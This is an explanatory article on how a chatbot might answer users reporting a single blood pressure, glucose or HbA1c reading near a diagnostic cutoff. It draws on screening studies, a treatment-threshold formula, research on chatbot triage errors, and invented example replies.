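Pedron, Hanselmann and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of population-based blood pressure screening on long-term cardiometabolic morbidity*, studied 14,592 Germans whose blood pressure was measured in a health survey. About two weeks later, people at or above 140/90 received a letter telling them they had hypertension and should see a doctor, which is very close to labelling someone after one occasion. Over nearly 17 years, people just above the cutoff had heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events at about the same rate as people just below it. The ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.64, so the letter could have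 prevented about a third of these events or none.

Seven years after the survey, people just above the cutoff were no more likely than those just below to know they had hypertension. Some may have forgotten the letter or had normal readings at the doctor's. A label apparently does little without useful follow-up. Pedron and colleagues cite studies in China and South Africa in which screening with counselling lowered blood pressure after two years. In England, referral to the national diabetes prevention programme, which depends on an HbA1c cutoff, has lowered patients' HbA1c and weight.

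These comparisons give averages for people near a cutoff. Someone with a single reading of 138 could have a usual systolic pressure of 150, and a false all-clear would harm that person more than the average person near the cutoff.

### Needless treatment and insurance

A person who is wrongly diagnosed may take drugs for years, and those drugs can have side effects. *Psychometric properties of a condition-specific PROM for the psychosocial consequences*, which describes a questionnaire about the effects of a hypertension label, says that about 60% of people diagnosed with hypertension have mild hypertension. It argues that trials haven't shown that drugs prevent cardiovascular disease in this group.

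People may repeat a chatbot's label to a doctor or on an insurance form, even though the chatbot can't prescribe and its answer doesn't automatically enter a medical record. American health insurers generally can't charge more for an existing condition, but life insurers can usually take one into account. None of the studies above measured the effects of repeating a chatbot's label.

### Missed hypertension and diabetes

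Undetected hypertension is common and dangerous. Pedron and colleagues cite estimates that high blood pressure causes 8.5 million deaths a year and that fewer than half of people with hypertension in high-income countries know they have it. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Hypertension in Adults* (2021) finds convincing evidence that screening and treatment substantially reduce cardiovascular events, with few major harms.

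The evidence review behind that recommendation includes a trial with 140,642 participants, in which some communities received a programme that included blood pressure screening. Physician's Weekly reports that these communities had about three fewer cardiovascular hospital admissions per 1,000 people a year, a reduction of 9%. That average includes people without undetected hypertension, so the benefit to each person with newly detected hypertension was presumably much larger, although screening was only one part of the programme.

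The same review also found that an initial clinic measurement identified only 54% of the people who had hypertension according to ambulatory monitoring. A chatbot that gave an all-clear to everyone with a reading below the cutoff would have wrongly reassured the other 46%.

Untreated diabetes can damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a severe lack of insulin can kill within days. Near the cutoff, the main danger is that someone told "you're fine" doesn't measure again for years. In KFF's March poll, many of the adults who had asked AI about their physical health had not followed up with a provider.

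### When ChatGPT was too calm

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched that January. They wrote 60 patient scenarios, varied details such as test results and comments from relatives, and compared the roughly 1,000 responses with doctors' assessments. According to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, the service's advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For example, its advice for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis was to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital immediately.

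The model handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it was often too cautious and correctly identified only 35% of the non-urgent cases. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told NPR that the model struggled to judge how long a patient could wait, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*.

OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. The study used invented scenarios, so it can't show how often real users get bad advice, and its percentages apply only to the version tested. Still, advising someone with ketoacidosis to wait a day is dangerous, even if it happens rarely.

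Users can also contribute to a false all-clear by leaving out details. In an Oxford study described by KIOS, two people asked a chatbot about the same life-threatening condition. One mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. The other didn't use those words, and the chatbot suggested taking aspirin and staying home. OpenAI says the study used an older model and that the company has since addressed some of the problems.

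### How likely is likely enough?

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula in 1980 for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Let p be the probability of disease, benefit the net gain from treating someone who has it, and harm the net loss from treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average if p × benefit is greater than (1 − p) × harm. The two sides are equal at the treatment threshold:

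p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the treatment threshold p* is 10%, so treatment can make sense even when the patient probably doesn't have the disease. The threshold rises to 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit.

The same formula can be used for other actions, such as measuring again. For the pharmacy customer, the chance that the usual systolic pressure is at least 130 is about 49% in the earlier example population. The benefits and harms below are invented, in arbitrary units:

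| Action now | Compared with | Benefit if usual level is 130 or more | Harm if it is lower | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure at home for a week | Doing nothing | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Say "you have hypertension" | Measuring first | 0.5 | 2 | 80% |
| Start a drug | Measuring first | 0.5 | 5 | 91% |

A 49% chance easily justifies measuring again, but not a label or a drug. Applying a label or starting a drug now has little benefit over waiting a week, because a week's delay does almost no harm at this blood pressure. At 49%, an action is worthwhile whenever its benefit is slightly greater than its harm, and it's hard to think of plausible figures that would make a week of home readings not worthwhile.

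The formula also implies that telling someone they don't need to measure again makes sense only if the chance that their usual level is high is below 5%. In the example population, that chance is 36% after a systolic reading of 128 and 15% after a reading of 120, so neither reading justifies that advice, although a person with a reading of 120 can wait longer before the next check.

Repeating a blood test costs more than using a home cuff. Gough and colleagues note that some published work discourages repeating HbA1c tests after a short time because doing so wastes health resources. If the harm of another measurement were 3 instead of 0.5, its threshold would rise to 23%, still well below 49%.

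### When measuring again is the wrong answer

Some people can't or won't measure again because they may have no cuff, no doctor or no intention of going back. For them, the realistic alternative to acting now is doing nothing, perhaps for years. If the benefit of acting on a possible diagnosis rises from 0.5 to 10 and the harm stays at 2, the threshold probability for acting falls from 80% to 17%. The customer could then reasonably cut down on salt and exercise more, as if their usual pressure were high. A chatbot can recommend these changes without saying "you have hypertension", because a change can be worthwhile even if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

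Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose someone with very high glucose is vomiting and breathing fast, which could mean diabetic ketoacidosis. If an unnecessary trip to hospital has a harm of 1 and a necessary one has a benefit of 1,000, going is the better choice whenever the probability of ketoacidosis is above about 0.1%. The person should therefore go immediately, even if ketoacidosis is unlikely. This is why under-triage in the ChatGPT Health study is a much worse error than sending someone with a minor complaint to a doctor.

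Repeating the same test doesn't help with bias either, such as the falsely low HbA1c that G6PD deficiency causes.

### Do models respond to costs?

A model that followed the formula would change its decision when the relative harm of each kind of error changed. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested this on two Qwen-2.5 and two Llama-3.1 models. They gave the models data on 768 women, including age, glucose and blood pressure, and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. They also told the models how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, with ratios up to 20 to 1.

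The formula puts the threshold at 1/21, or about 5%, if a missed case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and at 20/21, or about 95%, if the reverse is true. The models should therefore call a reading "high" more readily as missed cases become more harmful, and "low" more readily as false alarms do.

Liu and colleagues tested each model with three wordings of the same instruction, for a total of 12 combinations. Only two combinations moved in the right direction for both kinds of error. Both used a larger model with the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction. With one paraphrase, the larger Qwen model moved towards "low" as missed diagnoses became more serious. Many of the other combinations seemed to respond to the size of the number regardless of which error it described.

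The models didn't reliably combine the patient's risk with information about which type of error was worse, although the researchers could recover both from the models' internal activity. The recovered risk estimates were about as accurate as those of standard statistical methods.

When the prompt didn't mention costs, all four models tended to answer "high". They flagged 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes, but also 51% to 72% of those who didn't. ChatGPT Health made the opposite error in emergencies, so language models can err in either direction.

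These older models had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so current chatbots may do better. But a developer who tells a model to treat missed disease as the worse error should still check, with several wordings, that this makes the model more likely to flag possible disease.

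## What a good answer contains

With about a 49% chance that their usual pressure is above the American cutoff, the pharmacy customer should measure again. A good reply has to lead them from "do I have hypertension?" to that measurement without alarming them or sending them away satisfied. This order works for most single readings:

1. Check for danger signs, such as chest pain or new confusion, or vomiting and fast breathing with high glucose. In an emergency, nothing else in the reply matters. If the value and the message suggest no danger, the model can do this check silently.
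2. Say which range the reading falls in and whose guideline defines it. The model can be certain of this, and naming the guideline explains why another website may use a different word for the same number.
3. Say that the reading is not yet a diagnosis, and why. "This is not a diagnosis" sounds like a legal disclaimer unless a reason follows it.
4. Give the likely size of the variation in the user's own units. Few people can use a coefficient of variation, and someone whose laboratory reports mmol/L shouldn't have to convert.
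5. Ask the one or two questions whose answers would change the advice. Most other questions only delay it.
6. Name the next measurement and when to take it. Someone who hears only "keep an eye on it" might measure ten times in one evening.
7. Say what result would settle the matter. Otherwise the user can stop at the first reading they like.

The reply has to include the next step because some users won't get it from anyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a West Health-Gallup survey of about 5,600 American adults, in which 14% of those using AI for health information had skipped seeing a provider because of the answers they got.

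For the fourth step, the difference between two results is easier to understand than a standard deviation, and the user can check it by measuring again. The table uses the standard deviations from earlier sections: 10 mmHg for systolic pressure, 7.8 mg/dL for fasting glucose and 0.17 percentage points for HbA1c. Multiplying a standard deviation by 1.128 gives the average difference between two results, and multiplying it by 2.77 gives the difference that one pair in twenty exceeds. Both calculations assume that the person's usual level hasn't changed.

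| Measurement | Average difference between two results | One pair in twenty differs by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure at a clinic | 11 mmHg | 28 mmHg |
| Fasting glucose from a laboratory | 9 mg/dL (0.5 mmol/L) | 22 mg/dL (1.2 mmol/L) |
| HbA1c from a good laboratory | 0.2 points (2 mmol/mol) | 0.5 points (5 mmol/mol) |

The best question to ask depends on the reading:

| Missing fact | Why it can change the advice |
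|---|---|
| Symptoms | With a very high value, they can mean emergency care instead of another measurement |
| Pregnancy | Different cutoffs apply, high blood pressure is more urgent and HbA1c is misleading |
| Fasting | The fasting glucose ranges don't apply to someone who has just eaten |
| Rest, arm position and cuff | A poor measurement is worth repeating properly before anyone interprets it |
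| Earlier results | A second result in the diabetes range can complete a diagnosis, and several blood pressure readings allow an average |
| Medication | For someone already on treatment, the question is usually whether the treatment is working |

### Replies to five messages

The messages and replies here are invented, and they assume an adult in the United States.

When the pharmacy customer asks whether 132/78 means hypertension, a poor reply would be "Yes, you have stage 1 hypertension. Ask your doctor about medication." A better one is:

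> A reading of 132/78 is in the range that American guidelines call stage 1 hypertension. One reading can't show whether you have hypertension, because on another day the top number could easily be 10 points lower or higher. To find your usual pressure, you can measure at home for a week with an upper-arm cuff that fits. Each morning and evening, you would sit quietly for five minutes, rest your arm on a table, and take two readings. If the average, leaving out the first day, is at least 130 on top or 80 on the bottom, it would be best to take your readings to a doctor. Are you pregnant, or do you take blood pressure medicine? Either could change this advice.

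The average from such a week has a standard deviation of about 4 mmHg if each day's error is independent. In the earlier example population, the chance that someone's usual systolic level is 130 or more is 10% if their weekly average is 125, 65% if it is 132, and 87% if it is 135. A good answer therefore tells someone whose average is 132 that the result is still close to the cutoff, and that a doctor's advice will depend heavily on their other risks.

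Another user writes, "It was 128/78, so I'm fine." It would be easy to agree: "Yes, that's below 130/80, so you don't have hypertension." But the model should correct the conclusion without making the reading sound worse than it is:

> 128/78 is below the American cutoff for hypertension, although the top number is in the range called elevated. One reading can't rule out a usual pressure above the cutoff, because on another day you might get 118 or 138. This isn't urgent. Have you had higher readings before? If you have, or if you want to be surer, you could measure at home for a week and average the results. An average well below 130/80 would be reassuring. Otherwise, I'd have it checked again within a year.

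This advice is close to the advice for 132/78 because the two readings are nearly the same evidence.

Vagueness is a different kind of failure. Suppose someone without symptoms reports an HbA1c of 6.5% and the model replies, "Results can vary, so please consult a doctor." That is true, but it doesn't help the person understand the result or know which test to ask for. This reply does:

> An HbA1c of 6.5% is exactly where the American Diabetes Association's diabetes range begins. Without symptoms, a diagnosis requires a second result in the diabetes range, and another HbA1c could easily be 6.3% or 6.7%. Does your lab report also show a fasting glucose? If it is 126 mg/dL or more, the two results together meet the criteria for diabetes. If the report doesn't show one, I suggest asking your doctor for a fasting glucose test in the next week or two. It would help to mention any anaemia, kidney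 disease, recent transfusion or pregnancy, because these can make HbA1c misleading. Becoming very thirsty, urinating much more than usual or losing weight without trying would each be a reason to contact a doctor the same day.

The reply suggests a glucose test rather than another HbA1c because a glucose test doesn't share HbA1c's biases.

For a finger-prick reading of 127 mg/dL on waking, "That's over 126, so you have diabetes" makes two mistakes. It treats one result as a diagnosis, and it applies a laboratory cutoff to a home meter. A better reply explains both:

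> A fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more is in the American Diabetes Association's diabetes range, but that cutoff is for blood from a vein. Home meters can be off by 15%, so a laboratory might have found anything from about 110 to 150. Did you have anything except water in the eight hours before the test? If you did, the fasting ranges don't apply. More finger-pricks won't settle whether you have diabetes. I suggest asking your doctor for a fasting glucose and an HbA1c at the same visit in the next few weeks. Two results in the diabetes range would confirm diabetes.

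The range comes from dividing 127 by 1.15 and by 0.85. It doesn't include the person's own variation from morning to morning, so another day's laboratory result could fall outside it.

The last user reports 184/122 and chest pain. A model that has learned to be cautious about single readings might reply, "One reading isn't enough to diagnose hypertension. Rest for five minutes and measure again." That would be reasonable advice for the pharmacy customer, but here it could be fatal. The model should stop after the first step:

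> Call 911 now. Chest pain with a blood pressure of 184/122 could mean a heart attack or another emergency. Don't wait to measure again, and don't drive yourself.

If a user reports a blood pressure of 184/122 but doesn't mention symptoms, the model should ask about them before discussing ranges or cuffs. It should name specific symptoms, since the user may not connect blurred vision or sudden weakness with blood pressure.

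### When the user shares months of readings

Suppose a user has measured their blood pressure at home once a week for 12 weeks, always after breakfast and with the same monitor. The systolic readings were 122, 135, 125, 115, 137, 126, 119, 130, 140, 118, 128 and 129, and the diastolic readings were all in the 70s. Today's reading is 138/78, and the user asks, "Is my blood pressure getting worse?"

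A good reply would compare today's reading, 138/78, with the previous 12. Their systolic average is 127, with a standard deviation of about 8 mmHg, so 138 is about 1.4 standard deviations above average. One of the 12 was higher, and including today's reading raises the average only to 128. A poor reply would interpret only the newest number, for example by saying "138/78 is stage 1 hypertension, and it's up from 129 last week."

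To check for a trend, the model can compare the first six weeks with the next six. Those averages are 126.7 and 127.3. With this much scatter, the difference between two six-reading averages has a standard deviation of about 4.5 mmHg, so these data could hide a small rise but give no sign of one. The model could reply:

> Probably not. The top numbers in your 13 readings average 128, and that average hardly changed between the first six weeks and the next six. Today's 138 is within your usual spread of 115 to 140. An average of 128 is in the American "elevated" range, just below the cutoff for hypertension, and your usual level is probably between about 123 and 132. Are these all the readings you took, and did you change any medicines during this time? If the readings are complete and nothing changed, you could carry on as you are and check the average again in three months.

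The model should check with the user whether the list is complete, because people may save only the readings that worried them. It should also separate readings taken before and after a change of medicine or a switch to a new monitor. Otherwise the average could hide a real change, or a difference between monitors could look like one.

Having more data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. ChatGPT had a columnist's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol when it gave his heart health a D, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it based much of that assessment on one Apple Watch measurement.

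### Which monitor to use

Advice to measure at home is useful only if the monitor is accurate, and many monitors on sale lack proper evidence of accuracy. The American Medical Association's *Why your patients should think twice on cuffless BP devices* quotes an article about a study of the 100 best-selling blood pressure devices on Amazon, 81% of which hadn't been adequately validated. The quoted article concludes that three in four patients who monitor at home may not be getting accurate readings. That goes beyond the data, because the 81% is a share of products, not patients, and a monitor that hasn't been adequately validated may still be accurate.

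Chatbots don't reliably identify which home blood pressure monitors have been validated. In a study that the American Heart Association publicised in October 2026, researchers asked four AI tools about 324 home monitors, 179 of which were not validated. *Don't Trust AI For Blood Pressure Monitor Recommendations, Study Warns* (Thompson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity were right 63% to 83% of the time, and Google's Gemini 86% to 91%. The 63% is a poor result, because a tool that answered "not validated" every time would have been right for 55% of the monitors.

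The researchers asked chatbots about the status of particular monitors, not which one to buy, although Thompson describes the problem as chatbots often recommending unvalidated monitors. The chatbots had more trouble with the validated monitors. They accurately identified these only about two-thirds of the time, according to the headline of the association's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. A chatbot that wrongly rejects a good monitor might cost the user money, but every reading they take could be biased if it wrongly approves a bad one.

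A language model can avoid both errors by sending the user to an up-to-date list instead of answering from memory. One such list is the US Blood Pressure Validated Device Listing, which Smith describes in *Thousands of devices measure BP. Know which ones to trust*. A language model with web search can look up the monitor's exact model number itself. For someone who hasn't bought a monitor yet, the American Heart Association recommends an automatic upper-arm cuff and advises against wrist and finger monitors, according to AARP's *Best Blood Pressure Monitors of 2026*.

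### Scoring the uncertainty in a reply

Developers can score replies like these with the rubric in Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo's *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, published in September 2026 and revised in October. It scores seven areas from 1 to 5, including factual accuracy, reasoning over time, uncertainty and safety. The middle column below summarises its scale for expressed uncertainty, and the last column applies the scale to the pharmacy reading.

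| Score | What the reply does | Example for 132/78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expresses false certainty | "You have hypertension." |
| 2 | Hedges generically | "This may be high. Please consult a doctor." |
| 3 | Names the source of the uncertainty | "With only one reading, I can't tell what your usual pressure is." |
| 4 | Separates what is established from what is uncertain or missing, with suitable confidence | "This reading is in the stage 1 range. Your usual pressure could be on either side of the cutoff, because one reading can easily be 10 points off." |
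| 5 | Also grades its conclusions and, where relevant, gives a proportionate next step | The same, followed by "A week of home readings would give a much better estimate." |

A reply that only names the source of the uncertainty scores 3, while "please consult a doctor" scores 2. To score 5, the reply must also help the user reduce the uncertainty or explain why nobody can resolve it yet. Such an explanation matters near a cutoff, where even a week of readings may not give a clear answer.

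Under the rubric, a reply that fails to ask for an essential fact can't score above 2 for information seeking, even if its other questions are useful. The test case's writer has to decide in advance which facts are essential. For "my glucose is 112", whether the person had fasted is clearly essential. For a blood pressure of 132/78, few facts would change the advice to measure at home.

Jiang and colleagues score a reply higher on reasoning over time if it gives the size and clinical meaning of a trend as well as its direction. They record critical safety errors separately, so good scores elsewhere can't make up for them. A reply fails if it gives a user with chest pain a carefully qualified explanation of measurement error but doesn't advise them to seek emergency care.

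Jiang and colleagues have proposed this rubric but haven't yet tested whether different raters give the same scores or whether higher scores mean better care. They designed it mainly for reasoning over long hospital records, so using it for a chatbot's reply about one reading extends it beyond its main purpose. The uncertainty scale is still useful because it distinguishes vague caution from specific caution, which a check for the word "doctor" would miss.

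### What OpenAI wants from its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises this guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

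To be honest about a reading of 132/78, a model should state clearly which range the reading falls in, while acknowledging that it leaves uncertainty about the person's usual blood pressure. Respect for the user's agency is a reason to explain how to measure blood pressure, so that they can find out more for themselves. These are reasonable inferences from general principles, and they leave much to the model's judgement.

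The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already listed expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions as defaults, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The later *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A reading just above a cutoff is a difficult case because either a blunt diagnostic label or an uninformative hedge can seem responsible.

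Models don't always follow the norms their developers publish. In tests of earlier versions of the Spec, OpenAI found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover the whole document, including tone and personality, so a model could score well overall and still handle uncertainty badly. OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't fully reflect the October update, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

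### Whether to name the category

A developer could tell a model to give the reading and the cutoff but leave out names such as "prediabetes". These names sound like diseases, and a frightened reader may miss the caveat that follows. In the survey experiment on HbA1c labels, people expected to worry more once the label changed to "prediabetic". The caveat can also disappear if the user asks another chatbot to summarise the reply, since models often turn uncertain statements into definite ones.

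But users can easily look up the category, and someone who finds "stage 1 hypertension" on a website may think the model hid it and may trust the website's explanation instead. The user may also need the term to understand a laboratory report or talk to a doctor. The model can state the range with certainty, so omitting it fits poorly with OpenAI's emphasis on being truthful about what a model knows.

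Naming the category is probably better, as long as the name clearly describes the reading ("Your result is in the prediabetes range") rather than the person ("you're prediabetic"). The experiment didn't compare these two wordings, so it's unknown how much worry the first would prevent.

### Numbers or words

A percentage is more precise than a verbal estimate. One reader could take "You may well have a usual pressure above 130" to mean a 40% chance and another an 80% chance, whereas "49%" is unambiguous. Percentages also make it easier to check whether a model's confidence changes sensibly from one reading to the next.

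The right percentage depends heavily on age, which the user often leaves out. The chatbot would then have to choose a population without saying so, and "49%" would look more exact than it is. Some readers might also mistake it for the chance of having a heart attack.

For most replies, stating how much readings vary is a good compromise. "On another day it could easily be 10 points lower or higher" gives a number, doesn't require the user's age and lets the user see how close the reading is to the cutoff. If the user asks for a probability, the model should give a rough one and state the assumption behind it, such as "about even for a typical middle-aged adult". This approach would also fit the rubric, because Jiang and colleagues want conclusions graded as established, probable, possible or unresolved, but don't require numerical probabilities.

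### Answer first or ask first

The best evidence for asking first comes from a British trial with 1,298 participants, the same Oxford study in which two people described one dangerous headache in different words. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave members of the public medical scenarios and had them use either a chatbot or another source of their choice. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, reports these results:

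| Who supplied the information | Correct condition | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, who entered the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| Participants, in their own conversations | 34% | 44% |

The chatbots did much worse with real people, who often left out details needed for the diagnosis. Participants who used a chatbot did no better than those who used other sources, typically a search engine. Lin, a doctor, concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients may not realise is relevant.

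That conclusion is plausible, but the trial didn't compare chatbots that asked more questions with ones that asked fewer. Its participants also had to work out what was wrong from a detailed scenario, while someone who reports 132/78 has already given the most important fact. Most answers to a follow-up question wouldn't change the advice to measure at home.

Answering first also helps because a user who gets three questions and no information may close the chat. If the question comes after the answer, the user has something useful even without replying. Mowshowitz's commentary on the new Model Spec describes a similar approach to ambiguous requests, in which the model covers the possible meanings if it can and asks for clarification as needed.

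The model should ask first when the missing fact could make the situation urgent, such as whether someone with a reading of 184/122 has symptoms, or whether a woman with a reading of 162/112 might be pregnant. In most other cases it can answer for each possibility and then ask. To "my glucose is 112", it could reply, "If you hadn't eaten for eight hours, that's in the prediabetes range, and a lab test could check it. If you'd just had breakfast, it's normal. Which was it?"
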